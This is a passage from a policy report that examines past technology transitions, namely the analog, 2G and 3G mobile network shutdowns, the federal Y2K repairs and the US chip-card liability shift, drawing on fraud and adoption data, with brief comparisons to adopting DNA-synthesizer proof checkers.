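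At the same event, Rob Folliard of the station owner Gray said that it is hard to get manufacturers to commit to compatible equipment without a firm date. Edward Czarnecki, a board member of the group that develops the standard, made a similar case in an FCC filing. He used game theory to conclude that an open-ended transition is the policy least able to coordinate stations, manufacturers and viewers (Winslow, 2026, *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*). Both men have a stake in the new standard, but the burst of activity around each American cutoff in 2009 gives their argument some support. Low-power broadcasters, the last to give up analog, oppose any mandate that would include them.

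## Incident reports from mobile network closures

When a mobile carrier closes an old network, a fire alarm or a car's crash alert may lose its connection, and the owner may not find out until an emergency. The end of analog broadcasts was easier to notice because households could see that their televisions had stopped working. In the United States, a federal rule set the date for the first mobile network closures, and the carriers chose the later dates.

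### Why devices outlast their networks

A device can connect only to a network that uses a radio standard it supports. Carriers introduce a new standard about every ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Decommissioning 3G Networks* (2022). The first American mobile phones were analog, followed by the digital generations from 2G to 5G. Carriers eventually close each old network to reuse its radio spectrum and stop paying to run old and new networks at the same time.

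Most phone owners barely notice a network closure, because they replace their phones every few years. But manufacturers also build cellular radios into cars, alarms and buses, which last much longer. BMW's 2016 Z4 relied on AT&T's 2G network for crash alerts, as Pressman (2016) reported in *AT&T Wireless Disconnecting Some BMW Cars' Roadside Assistance*. AT&T announced in 2012 that it would close that network and did so on January 1, 2017, when some of these cars were nearly new.

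Many owners do not know which network their devices use. In 2008, some alarm customers ignored the end of analog mobile service because they confused it with the end of analog television, according to ABC News' *Last Call*. Before Australia's 3G closure in 2024, industry experts warned that people with cardiac monitors or medical alarms might not realize their devices used 3G until the network shut down, the news agency AAP reported.

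### The end of analog service in 2008

In the early 1980s, the FCC required all cellular carriers to use one analog standard, so that a customer's phone would work in other cities and with the competing local carrier. By 2002, most Americans could choose among several digital carriers, and the rule was forcing the older carriers to run two networks. The FCC decided to end the requirement after a five-year delay (Federal Register, 2002), and carriers could close their analog networks from February 18, 2008.

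The FCC chose five years mainly to protect people with hearing aids, which digital phones interfered with, and people who kept an analog phone only to call 911, many of whom were elderly. The FCC noted that people used a handset for 1.5 to 2.5 years on average, so it expected donated digital phones to reach the 911-only users in time.

Companies that provide emergency services in cars objected that a radio built into a car must last ten years or more. The FCC replied that these companies and the carmakers controlled the choice of radio, and that the five-year transition period would help them too. When General Motors ended its analog OnStar service at the close of 2007, it said that about 90% of subscribers' cars had digital equipment or could accept it. OnStar had about 5 million subscribers, so roughly half a million were left without service. Owners could not upgrade cars with analog-only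 equipment, according to the FCC's *Requirement for Analog Cellular Service Expires in February* (2008). Two customers in Pennsylvania sued GM for repairs or upgrades.

The alarm industry asked the FCC to keep analog service for two more years. When the agency signaled it would refuse, the Alarm Industry Communications Committee (AICC) and the alarm company ADT asked for nine more months in smaller metropolitan areas. They said that 950,000 analog alarm radios still needed replacing and that installers could replace only 350,000 to 450,000 before the cutoff, according to Security Sales & Integration's *FCC Denies AMPS Extension; Upholds 'Sunset' Date* (2007). The FCC refused again that June, saying that keeping analog could slow the spread of phones that report a 911 caller's location, and that the industry had time to replace every radio that served as an alarm's main connection.

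The industry's own figures support the FCC on timing. An AICC survey from about 2005 found just under 1 million analog alarms, of which about 850,000 used the mobile network only as a backup for the phone line. The other 150,000 or so were well within the number installers said they could replace. The 950,000 figure also looks out of date, because by the summer of 2007 manufacturers believed only about 400,000 analog alarms were left.

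The FCC's date allowed carriers to close their analog networks but did not require it. AT&T and Verizon planned to switch theirs off that day. Illinois Valley Cellular, a rural carrier, planned to keep its network running because local wind turbines used analog radios that would be difficult and expensive to replace.

### Carriers set the dates for 2G and 3G

No federal rule required carriers to keep 2G or 3G running, so each company chose its own date.

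| Network | First announced | Closing date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog (FCC rule) | 2002 | From February 18, 2008 | None; FCC refused two requests |
| AT&T 2G | 2012 | January 1, 2017 | None |
| AT&T 3G | February 2019 | From February 22, 2022 | None |
| Verizon 3G | 2016 | December 31, 2022 | Twice, from 2019 to 2020 and then to 2022 |

Four years was not enough time for San Francisco's transit agency to move its vehicles off AT&T's 2G network. About 70% of them still depended on it when it closed, Computerworld reported, and passengers began to receive wildly inaccurate arrival predictions. The agency said the shutdown had "started sooner than expected". It was moving its vehicles to 3G, which AT&T closed five years later. The 3G closures threatened arrival predictions on more than 650 displays at the city's stops, according to Route Fifty's *3G sunset could impact public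 safety services* (2022). An agency that upgrades to an already old standard may soon have to pay for another upgrade.

Verizon said it had moved its 3G shutdown date to minimize disruption for customers. AT&T kept its date and gave three years' notice, less than it gave for 2G, although there were more alarms to convert. The alarm industry had about 2.4 million cellular radios at the time of the 2G closure. By 2021, it had 3.6 million on AT&T's 3G network and another 2.4 million on Verizon's, according to *AT&T's 3G shutdown plans are 'harmful, even deadly,' warns alarm industry* (Dano, 2021).

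### The alarm industry's request for ten more months

In May 2021, the Alarm Industry Communications Committee petitioned the FCC to make AT&T keep its 3G network running until December 31, 2022, the date Verizon planned to close its own. Replacing an alarm's radio could take a technician up to three hours, and the pandemic had kept technicians out of homes and offices. A plug-in device could pass an old alarm's signal to the 4G network, but a chip shortage limited production.

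AT&T answered that customers had had enough time. In *AT&T Guides Customers' Transition from 3G, Unlocking 5G Benefits*, Marsh (2022), an AT&T executive, wrote that the company had shipped about 2 million replacement phones and offered businesses over $100 million in incentives. She added that ADT, one of the largest alarm companies, expected to finish its transition before the deadline. AT&T also disputed the FCC's power to intervene. The FCC does not require wireless carriers to get permission before closing a network, but the advocacy group Public Knowledge argued that the agency could intervene under its general power over unreasonable practices.

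The FCC never ruled on the petition before the shutdown began. AICC's *AT&T 3G Sunset Update* (2022) attributes this to a deadlock among the commissioners, because the Senate had not confirmed a fifth. Instead, FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel helped arrange for some devices on AT&T's network to connect through T-Mobile's 3G network, which was due to stay on until July 1. The AICC thought this could keep several hundred thousand alarms connected, but alarm companies had to arrange it themselves and only certain SIM cards qualified. According to Communications Daily's *FCC Unlikely to Delay AT&T 3G Sunset* (2022), the industry asked for at least 60 days to work out the details, but Rosenworcel indicated that the FCC was unlikely to force a delay.

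By then, the industry estimated that it had replaced about 4 million of the 6 million radios in place at the end of 2020. At that pace, nearly 300,000 a month, replacing the rest would have taken about seven months. The ten-month request therefore looked reasonable, though the last customers were probably the hardest to reach. The AICC told Fierce Network that companies were calling, texting and going door to door. The 6 million included alarms on Verizon's network, so some of the remaining 2 million would presumably have kept working until December anyway.

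### Cars, medical alarms and elevators

In the last weeks before AT&T shut down its 3G network, that network carried less than 1% of the company's mobile data traffic. Traffic share is a poor measure of the safety risk, because a fire alarm sends almost no data until there is a fire. In May 2019, Telit, which makes connected devices, estimated that more than 80 million devices in North America used 3G.

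The Congressional Research Service collected estimates for several kinds of equipment:

- AARP, which represents older Americans, estimated that 3 million people used personal medical alarms. The AICC thought that 500,000 to 600,000 home health monitors still needed upgrading days before AT&T's shutdown.
- About 260,000 Jaguar Land Rover vehicles in the United States faced possible loss of service. General Motors said that up to 20 million OnStar subscribers worldwide might be affected, but it planned a free software update for models made after 2015.
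- More than 100,000 school buses, emergency vehicles, trucks and other vehicles used 3G for safety, legal compliance or logistics.

The AICC also warned about people calling for help from elevators, but gave no count of the elevators involved.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies or groups that wanted more time or help, and the figures describe devices at risk before the networks closed. Some owners upgraded in time and others had a second connection, so the figures cannot show how many alarms failed to report a real fire or how many cars failed to report a crash.

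### Australia's postponement in 2024

TPG, which operates the Vodafone network in Australia, closed 3G in January 2024, and Telstra and Optus planned to follow later that year. In March, the Senate opened an inquiry whose terms of reference included access to emergency calls and the number of devices affected (Australian Senate, 2024, interim report). A witness told the committee in July that close to one million devices would stop working.

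That total was uncertain because Telstra could not identify every device on its network. The committee asked for a delay until 4G coverage was at least as good as 3G coverage and the government and carriers had made their best effort to count the affected devices. Telstra and Optus did not make the closure conditional on the count, but they agreed to delay it by about two months, to October 28, and to run another publicity campaign.

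Farmers later told the Australian Senate inquiry about dropped calls, slow data and expensive replacements. One had to spend between 10,000 and 20,000 Australian dollars on equipment despite living inside the guaranteed coverage area, according to the final report. Some had placed weather stations or shearing sheds where 3G reached beyond the official coverage maps, and lost the signal when 3G closed.

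In its response, the Australian Government (2025) said that only a small number of coverage complaints related to the closure, citing weekly reports from Telstra and Optus. The two companies had promised equivalent coverage only inside their published maps. Farmers who lost a useful signal outside those maps could not complain of a broken promise, so the complaint figures probably understate the loss. The figures still make a widespread collapse in ordinary phone service unlikely.

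### Phones that could not call emergency services

Some Australian phones could make ordinary calls and use data on 4G but still needed 3G to call Triple Zero (000), the emergency number. Their owners would have had no obvious reason to replace them. The communications minister directed the regulator to stop carriers from serving these phones, in August 2024 according to the government or on September 5 according to the Senate report. Carriers had to identify the phones, warn the owners, help them find another phone if necessary and then cut off service. A department official told the Senate that the purpose was "to force customer action".

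Blocking phones that could not reach Triple Zero made the fault obvious to their owners, but it also cut off phones that otherwise worked. The final blocking order came only days before the shutdown, according to an opinion piece in Independent Australia. The regulator has since revised its rules because testing showed that some phones could be fixed and that others might fail to connect only because of temporary network problems, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero*. A new standard for emergency calls on phones supplied in Australia was due to take effect on December 4, 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Australia updates mobile phone standards to strengthen triple zero access*.

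Each incident needs its own investigation, as one death after a failed emergency call shows. During the Senate inquiry, a phone company examined the death and concluded that the 3G closure was not responsible, AAP reported. The company said that the area had previously had little or no coverage and that its 4G upgrades had allowed the other calls to connect. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an outside investigator could check its claim about earlier coverage.

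In November 2025, TPG reported that a customer in Sydney had died after failing to reach Triple Zero on an older Samsung phone whose software could not place the call. This is much closer to the failure the blocking rule was meant to prevent. The incident shows how a phone can fail, but not whether an ambulance would have saved the customer.

The best-known Australian failures came from an Optus outage on September 18, 2025, not from the 3G closure. Several people died after the outage stopped callers from reaching Triple Zero, and it became the main subject of another inquiry, the Australian Senate's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025). In September 2026, that inquiry called the emergency-call failures "catastrophic" and urged the government to consider taking over the service from Telstra, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

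Investigators can establish that someone was harmed and trace the fault to a phone, a network or a coverage gap. To estimate how often this happens, they would also need to know how many affected devices people tried to use in an emergency. A phone that never connects may leave no record with any carrier, and an alarm that has lost its connection may go unnoticed if nobody needs it.

### The 2G networks still to close in Europe

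Many European carriers closed 3G first and kept 2G, which many elevators, alarms and cars still depend on. Switzerland's Swisscom was an exception and ended 2G around the start of 2021. Orange first aimed to end 2G in France by the end of 2025, then scheduled closures by region during 2026. Deutsche Telekom announced that it will end 2G in Germany on June 30, 2028. British carriers have agreed to end 2G by 2033, which will also affect some smart meters.

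Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to call emergency services automatically after a serious crash, and the early systems use 2G or 3G. A German car built in 2024 with one of these systems will be about four years old when Deutsche Telekom's 2G network closes.

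## Progress reports on year 2000 repairs

The year 2000 (Y2K) problem had a fixed deadline, unlike the mobile network shutdowns, which some carriers rescheduled. Many computers stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, they might treat the new year as 1900. Organizations around the world spent the late 1990s finding and repairing these computers, and U.S. federal agencies reported their progress every quarter.

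### The fault and the repair steps

Early programmers dropped the "19" from years to save storage space, which was then very expensive. In 1999, a program written this way could calculate the age of someone born in 1930 as 99 − 30 = 69. A year later, it would calculate 00 − 30 = −30. *The Y2K scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2004), recounts that the programmers either did not think that far ahead or assumed their systems would be gone by then. The fault could also affect chips built into equipment such as elevators and heating systems.

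GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a 1997 guide for federal agencies, divides the work into awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Organizations began by taking inventory of their systems, as those preparing for post-quantum cryptography do today. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that many found their lists were inaccurate or that they had none.

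Next, staff decided which systems were mission-critical and should be handled first. They then repaired, replaced or retired each system. They tested the repaired ones individually, then together with the systems that exchanged data with them. They also wrote contingency plans, such as switching to manual work, in case something failed anyway.

Ranking individual systems was not enough, because one benefit payment might pass through several federal and state computers. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1999), testimony with the same title as the guide, describes the government's response. In March 1999, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervised the federal repairs, named 42 high-impact programs, including Medicare and food stamps. Each program's lead agency had to identify everyone involved in delivering it and check that they all had adequate plans. Eleven months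 earlier, GAO had recommended setting government-wide priorities.

### Two ways to repair a date

The more thorough repair was to expand the year field to four digits. This meant converting the stored data and changing every program that read it. Some of these programs were so old that programmers struggled to rebuild them.

Windowing, the cheaper repair, kept two-digit years and added a rule for guessing the century. The programmer chose a pivot year, and the program read years below it as 20xx and all others as 19xx. Joho the Blog's *Y2K’s 1% solution* (2020) cites a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of Y2K repairs used windowing.

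Suppose a company repaired its billing program with a pivot of 20. The program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. For a bill dated December 15, 1999 and due on January 14, 2000, the program correctly finds 30 days between the dates. Twenty years later, the company issues a bill dated December 15, 2019 and due on January 14, 2020. The program reads the due year as 1920 and treats the new bill as almost a century overdue.

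A pivot of 50 would have postponed the fault until 2050, but the program would then misread any date before 1950, including many customers' birth dates. Two programs with different pivots could also interpret a mortgage's final year, stored as "35", as 2035 in one and 1935 in the other. The Senate committee warned about such mismatches in February 2000.

Some repairs failed much sooner. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who kept a list of Y2K incidents, recalled that a temporary fix to his mail system stopped working on January 1, 2001.

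The best-documented fault of January 2020 was in Splunk, software that collects and searches records from other computers. According to Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, unpatched copies recognized two-digit years only up to 19. They would put wrong dates on new data. Customers could correct those dates only by patching the software and loading the data again. Splunk's replacement code accepts years only up to 29, so it would fail in the same way in 2030.

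Other cases are less clear. *The pull of the present* (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* report that thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts because of a clock fault. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) reports that a wrestling video game, WWE 2K20, stopped working at midnight and that its developers issued a fix within a day. The game is probably too new to contain a repair from the 1990s, although its programmers may have used a similar shortcut.

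New York parking meters also began refusing cards, but Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) attributes this to an anti-fraud setting that the operator had not updated. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020) cautions that the cause may have been unrelated to two-digit years. Windowing postponed the fault, but these reports do not show how often that fault caused failures in 2020.

### Federal progress from 1997 to 1999

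GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) acknowledges that the federal government started slowly. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, and the first government-wide progress report from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) described the situation as of May 1997. Spending gives a better idea of when serious work began. According to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), agencies spent $65 million in fiscal year 1996, $815 million in 1997, $2.6 billion in 1998 and an estimated $4.1 billion in 1999. About 80% of the five-year total fell in the two years from October 1997.

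In early 1998, OMB moved its target for finishing repairs from November 1999 to March 1999, to leave more time before the real deadline. The figures below cover mission-critical systems at the 24 largest agencies. The January figure is from GAO, the March figure from Willemssen, and the mid-May figure from a later GAO statement.

| Date | Share of mission-critical systems reported ready |
|---|---|
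| May 1997 | 21% |
| Reported in January 1999 | 61% |
| March 1999 (OMB's target date) | 92% |
| Mid-May 1999 | 93% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The share rose by 31 percentage points in the run-up to the March target and by only one point in about the next six weeks. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the target for all their critical systems. The Federal Aviation Administration missed it and finished most of its systems in June.

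Agencies reported their own progress, and independent checks sometimes contradicted their reports. The Department of Health and Human Services said that 54 systems run by outside Medicare contractors were ready at the end of 1998, but an independent contractor found such serious problems that GAO considered none of the systems ready. The March figure may therefore have been too high, although agencies had nine more months to correct mistakes.

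By December 14, agencies had finished 6,167 of 6,175 critical systems and more than 97% of the others. The eight unfinished critical systems belonged to the Departments of Defense and Justice and were mostly administrative.

A few systems still failed. The Defense Department lost the ability to process information from one satellite intelligence system and did not fully restore it until January 3. The department had presumably counted this system as ready, since its six unfinished systems were mainly administrative. An airport wind-shear alert system also failed at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who were outside the federal count and had not upgraded their own systems.

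OMB put the federal cost at $8.38 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. The figure left out replacements that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems.

The usual estimate of the cost for the whole United States is $100 billion, a Commerce Department figure that the Senate committee repeated in its final report. The consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion, and the research firm IDC estimated $134 billion. Organizations had no common method for counting the cost, and many assumed a dollar per line of code. Some of the money paid for new computers that companies would have bought a few years later.

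### Whether the spending was necessary

Supporters of the spending point to faults that engineers found in time. An article in the Gulf Times says that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, and that engineers found faults in computers controlling factories and offshore oil platforms. About 10% of Visa card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards and threatened fines of up to £10,000 a month until they corrected their systems.

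These examples show that the fault was real, but not that every organization needed to look for it in advance. An army needs to know before an air raid whether its missiles will fire, but an office can usually correct a wrong date on an invoice after a customer complains.

The official reviews in 2000 also defended the effort. The Senate Special Committee judged the spending necessary, and GAO concluded that critical services could have failed if government or business had ignored the problem. However, neither was neutral, because both had campaigned for the repairs, GAO in more than 160 reports and testimonies.

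Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, because countries and small firms that did little had few serious failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travelers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries did even less. Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and used "fix on failure" for the rest, correcting faults only after they appeared.

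Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner expected 35% of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000. Reportedly, no critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin concludes that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even without more repairs. That does not follow for organizations that had already repaired their systems, since the repairs may be why nothing failed, but the argument is better for organizations that had done nothing.

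Reports from abroad probably missed many small failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some. Companies had no reason to publicize a fault they could quietly fix. A long national blackout would have been much harder to hide, so Quiggin has good reason to say there were no disasters.

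The committee suggested that late starters had benefited from earlier work elsewhere, because they could use American diagnostic tools and multinational companies repaired their own foreign offices and factories. Quiggin replies that shared tools would not have saved much work if engineers really had to check huge numbers of individual devices. This is persuasive for devices but less so for software, because customers everywhere can install a vendor's fix for a widely used program. Quiggin also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, did not wait as Italy did. Somebody had to write the fixes first, but Australia could probably have relied more on other countries' work.

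The committee's other explanation was that the United States depended more on computers than most countries. Quiggin accepts that this could explain the lack of trouble in very poor countries, but not in Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. Some countries may have had little old code because they computerized late, but that is a weak explanation for Italy.

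Some countries that started late still made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, set computer clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand over the new year. These measures cost much less than the American program, which supports Quiggin's view that a cheaper response was possible.

The clearest sign of excess is in the checking of built-in chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2% to 3% of them would fail, but tests late in 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. The District of Columbia had listed over 63,000 devices with such chips, from traffic signals to defibrillators, and decided that 25,000 of them, about 40%, were critical and needed replacing. That looks like far too many, even though a device can contain several chips and some devices may have been due for replacement anyway.

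In comments under *Y2K*, a retrospective 25 years later, Quiggin agreed with the other side that repairs to critical systems that relied on correct dates had been a success. The two sides still disagree about the work on less important systems. Much of that work could probably have waited, but OMB's total combines both kinds, so it is not enough to determine how much federal agencies could have saved.

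### Why the date held

The year 2000 deadline was fixed, unlike the end of analog television, which Congress had postponed. Organizations also suffered from their own failures. A company that could not pay its staff or bill its customers would have been in trouble within days. Quiggin adds that managers, especially in the United States, risked blame and lawsuits if an unrepaired system failed, but risked very little by spending too much.

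Federal agencies had further reasons to finish their repairs. A House subcommittee graded their progress, and Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. A procurement rule generally required them to buy only products that were ready for 2000 or that they could make ready.

Owners could postpone the problem on their own machines, without anyone's permission, by setting back the clock or choosing a pivot year. Many systems that met the deadline therefore had only a temporary repair.

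The speed of year 2000 repairs is weak evidence of how long it takes to replace hardware, because programmers could repair a program once and copy it to thousands of machines. Even the hardware that was replaced was mostly standard equipment already on the market. The District of Columbia had installed all but 30 of its 25,000 replacement devices by mid-December 1999, and it planned to install 3,806 personal computers in about three weeks. By contrast, a laboratory could not order a synthesizer with a proof checker until a manufacturer had designed and tested one.

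Synthesizer owners would also have less incentive to act than organizations facing Y2K did. A broken payroll system hurts its owner, but a synthesizer without a proof checker works as well as before, and its misuse would mostly harm other people. In its comments on GAO's review, OMB called Y2K much simpler than computer security because Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while security threats keep changing. Proof-checking hardware would have to withstand those changing threats for as long as it was in use.

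## Fraud data on the United States move to chip cards

Before October 2015, an American shop that accepted a counterfeit card usually lost nothing, because the bank that had issued the real card covered the fraud. Shops therefore had little reason to buy terminals that could detect counterfeits. The card networks addressed this by making shops pay for the fraud.

### How a chip resists counterfeiting

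A magnetic stripe gives a terminal the same unencrypted data with every swipe. Criminals who broke into a shop's payment system could install software that copied this data before the system encrypted it. They then wrote the data onto another card's stripe, and terminals could not distinguish the copy from the original.

A chip is a tiny computer. It creates a new code for each purchase, and the customer's bank checks the code before approving the payment, as Hyman explains in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes* (2026). A thief who records one code cannot use it for another purchase.

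Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work in old terminals, and thieves could still copy the stripes. *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (Figliola 2016) describes a partial remedy from the United Kingdom, where the stripe carries a flag showing that the card has a chip. A chip terminal detects the flag on a copied stripe and alerts the shop, but a terminal without a chip reader still accepts the copy.

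Chips do not protect online purchases, because nobody inserts the card. A chip card that needs only a signature also does little to stop someone who has stolen the card. Most American banks chose signatures over personal identification numbers (PINs), partly because no bank wanted its card to be the only one in a customer's wallet that required a PIN.

### Who pays for a $500 counterfeit purchase

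Visa announced its plans in August 2011, and Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed in 2012. From October 1, 2015, their rules would shift liability for counterfeit cards to whichever side had not adopted EMV, the chip standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. No law required the change, and a shop could keep its old terminal if it accepted the risk. In Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* (2025), a payments executive recalled that some salespeople nonetheless told shops they faced an "EMV mandate".

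The table shows who bears the loss if a thief copies the stripe of a customer's card and uses the copy to spend $500 in a shop.

| Who has upgraded to chips | Before October 1, 2015 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Bank | Bank |
| Only the bank | Bank | Shop |
| Only the shop | Bank | Bank |
| Both | Bank | Bank |

The rule changes the outcome only when the bank has issued a chip card but the shop can read only the stripe. A bank that issues chip cards can therefore pass its counterfeit losses to every shop that has not upgraded. A shop can pass them back by installing a chip terminal, which should also stop most of the fraud on chip cards, because the terminal should require the chip and the thief's copy doesn't have one.

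This arrangement works because card fraud is common and each disputed purchase leaves a record of the card and the shop. It would work poorly for DNA synthesizers, because a misused synthesizer might cause a single enormous loss that investigators could not trace and no laboratory could pay for.

### Cards, terminals and transactions

Chip payments made up 0.03% of American in-person card transactions between July 2013 and June 2014, according to ATM Marketplace. The networks had announced the liability date by then, but it had not arrived.

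The later card and transaction figures come from EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own. Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards* gives the figures for 2015 and 2016, and Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Global POS Card Transactions Now Involve EMV Chip Cards* gives those for 2017. The 2018 and 2019 figures are in Digital Transactions (2020), the 2022 figures are in RFID Roundup's *More than 93% of card present payments worldwide were made using EMV* (2023), and the 2024 figures are in *EMV at 10*. Visa's storefront counts are the best available guide to terminals.

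| Year | Cards with a chip | Storefronts accepting chips | In-person transactions by chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 26% | About 8.5% (September) | 2.0% |
| 2016 | 52.2% | No figure | 18.6% |
| 2017 | 58.5% | 50% (March), 59% (December) | 41.2% |
| 2018 | 842 million cards | 68% (December) | 53.5% |
| 2019 | 1.07 billion cards | 80% (June) | 63% |
| 2022 | 65.0% | No figure | 87.2% |
| 2024 | About 68% | No figure | 93.5% |

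The 2015 storefront share is an estimate based on Visa's count of 392,000 locations that September. The transaction figures cover twelve months, so EMVCo cautions that they can understate current use during a rollout.

Banks moved to chips faster than shops at first, but since 2017 the share of cards with chips has risen slowly, while the share of transactions made with chips has more than doubled. People seem to seldom use the cards without chips. In June 2019, 72% of Visa cards had a chip, and those cards accounted for 99% of payment volume, according to Visa (2019). If the 3.7 million storefronts with chip terminals were 80% of the total, more than 900,000 still did not accept chips, and a thief could use a copied stripe at any of them.

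One industry forecast was for 95% of cards and terminals to have chips by the end of 2017. That December, 58.5% of cards had them, and Visa (2017) reported that 59% of storefronts accepted them. The research firm Aite Group had forecast that 59% of terminals would be ready by the end of 2015, two years before Visa reported the same percentage for storefronts.

The measures differ slightly because Visa counted a storefront only if it had completed a chip transaction in the past 30 days. A count of equipment would also include shops with new terminals they could not yet use. Alter and Neumann (2015), in *The U.S. Migration to EMV*, were more accurate in warning that it might take up to five years for enough merchants to convert.

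### The Kansas City Fed study of chargebacks

When a customer reports a purchase that somebody else made, the customer's bank decides whether the shop is liable under the card network's rules. If so, the bank takes the money back through the company that processes the shop's card payments, which is called a chargeback. The shop can dispute the chargeback and sometimes recovers the money.

Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, used chargebacks to measure the rule's effect on merchants. They collected totals from several payment processors for the year from October 2013, before the rule, and the year from October 2015, immediately after it began. The first sample covered a little over 20% of US Visa and Mastercard payments made without a PIN, and the second about 30%. For each type of merchant, they subtracted the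 chargebacks that merchants had successfully disputed and divided the remaining losses by sales.

The table gives merchants' losses to in-person fraud in cents per $100 of sales. The last column is the chip's share of in-person sales by value in the second year.

| Type of merchant | Before the rule | After the rule | After, stripe payments only | Chip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.02 | 6.88 | 9.24 | 26% |
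| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 1.41 | 17.18 | 25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 0.51 | 6.73 | 12.56 | 46% |
| Gas stations | 1.31 | 5.28 | 5.29 | 1% |
| Restaurants and bars | 0.98 | 2.59 | 2.99 | 13% |
| Airlines, hotels and car rental | 3.25 | 7.32 | 8.96 | 18% |

Merchants' losses rose more than sixfold overall and more than tenfold at department and grocery stores. Total fraud on stripe payments did not rise in national data, so Hayashi and colleagues conclude that most of the merchants' added losses had shifted from banks.

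When both the card and the terminal used a chip, merchants lost only 0.02 cents per $100 to fraud. Chips are much less effective at preventing fraud than that number suggests, because banks pay for most fraud on chip payments. The study cites Federal Reserve Board figures that count all losses, whoever bears them. In 2016, credit card fraud cost 12.2 cents per $100 on chip payments and 16.0 cents on stripe payments. For debit cards, the figures were 2.71 and 5.86 cents.

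The rule cannot explain the whole increase in every row of the table, because losses at gas stations quadrupled before it applied to them. Their losses rose by more cents per $100 than those of restaurants, which the rule did cover. Hayashi and colleagues suspect that criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes more heavily while they still could. The two samples also came from partly different processors, so some of the change may reflect a different mix of merchants.

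The last two columns suggest that the incentive worked. Apart from gas stations, which received special treatment, department and grocery stores had the most to lose from copied magnetic stripes, and they had moved a larger share of sales to chips than restaurants or the travel industry. However, many of these stores belong to large chains, and processors may have helped their biggest customers first.

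The study has other limits. It covers only the first year, when about three-quarters of in-person spending still used the stripe. In July 2016, Visa stopped banks from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25, which slightly reduced merchants' losses in the last months of the sample. The processors supplied only totals, so the researchers could not follow individual shops before and after an upgrade.

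A third sample, of debit payments that mostly used PINs, had far fewer fraud chargebacks. Even when customers swiped a stripe and entered a PIN, fraud chargebacks came to less than 0.02 cents per $100, compared with 11.05 cents for stripe payments in the main sample. The comparison is rough because PIN networks handle disputes differently, but PINs might have prevented much of the fraud without new chips.

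### Less counterfeit fraud, more online fraud

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had fully upgraded was 87% lower in the first quarter of 2019 than in the third quarter of 2015. Across all American merchants, it was 62% lower. The second figure is the better measure of the effect on the country, because criminals turned away by one shop can go to another. The decline across all merchants had grown from 48% in September 2018, according to Visa (2018).

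Visa's overall in-person fraud rate, which includes lost and stolen cards, fell by 40%. Visa had an interest in showing that its rule had worked, but these results fit what a chip can and cannot prevent.

Between 2015 and 2016, the Federal Reserve Board's estimate of fraud on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 on credit cards and from 14.7 to 17.8 cents on debit cards. Because these are rates, growth in online shopping alone does not explain the increases. But merchants' losses on remote debit payments had already risen from 10.2 cents in 2013 to 11.9 cents in 2015, so the move to chip cards probably does not explain all of the later increase.

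In the Kansas City data, merchants' online losses instead fell from 14.17 to 10.77 cents. Hayashi and colleagues distrust that result because their samples contained too few online payments. Chargeback data also leave out much of the loss, because online merchants often refund customers directly. Such refunds made up 72% of e-commerce fraud losses in 2015.

Earlier transitions make it plausible that chips pushed some fraud online. An Atlanta Fed study, which Figliola summarizes, looked at five countries that adopted chips with PINs. In all but France, fraud rose in remote purchases and in the use of counterfeit cards abroad. Many of those counterfeits were used in the United States, the last major market where stripes were standard. By 2012, the country had about half of the world's card fraud losses but only about a quarter of its card payments.

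The data are better evidence that the liability rule increased chip adoption than that it reduced total fraud. Chip use stayed close to zero for years after the networks announced the rule's start date, then reached 18.6% of transactions in 2016 and 41.2% in 2017. No other obvious cause fits this timing. Counterfeit fraud then fell, and the way chips work explains the fall. But there is no way to observe how much fraud would have occurred without the rule, and some counterfeiters presumably switched to online fraud.

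### Small shops, cash machines and fuel pumps

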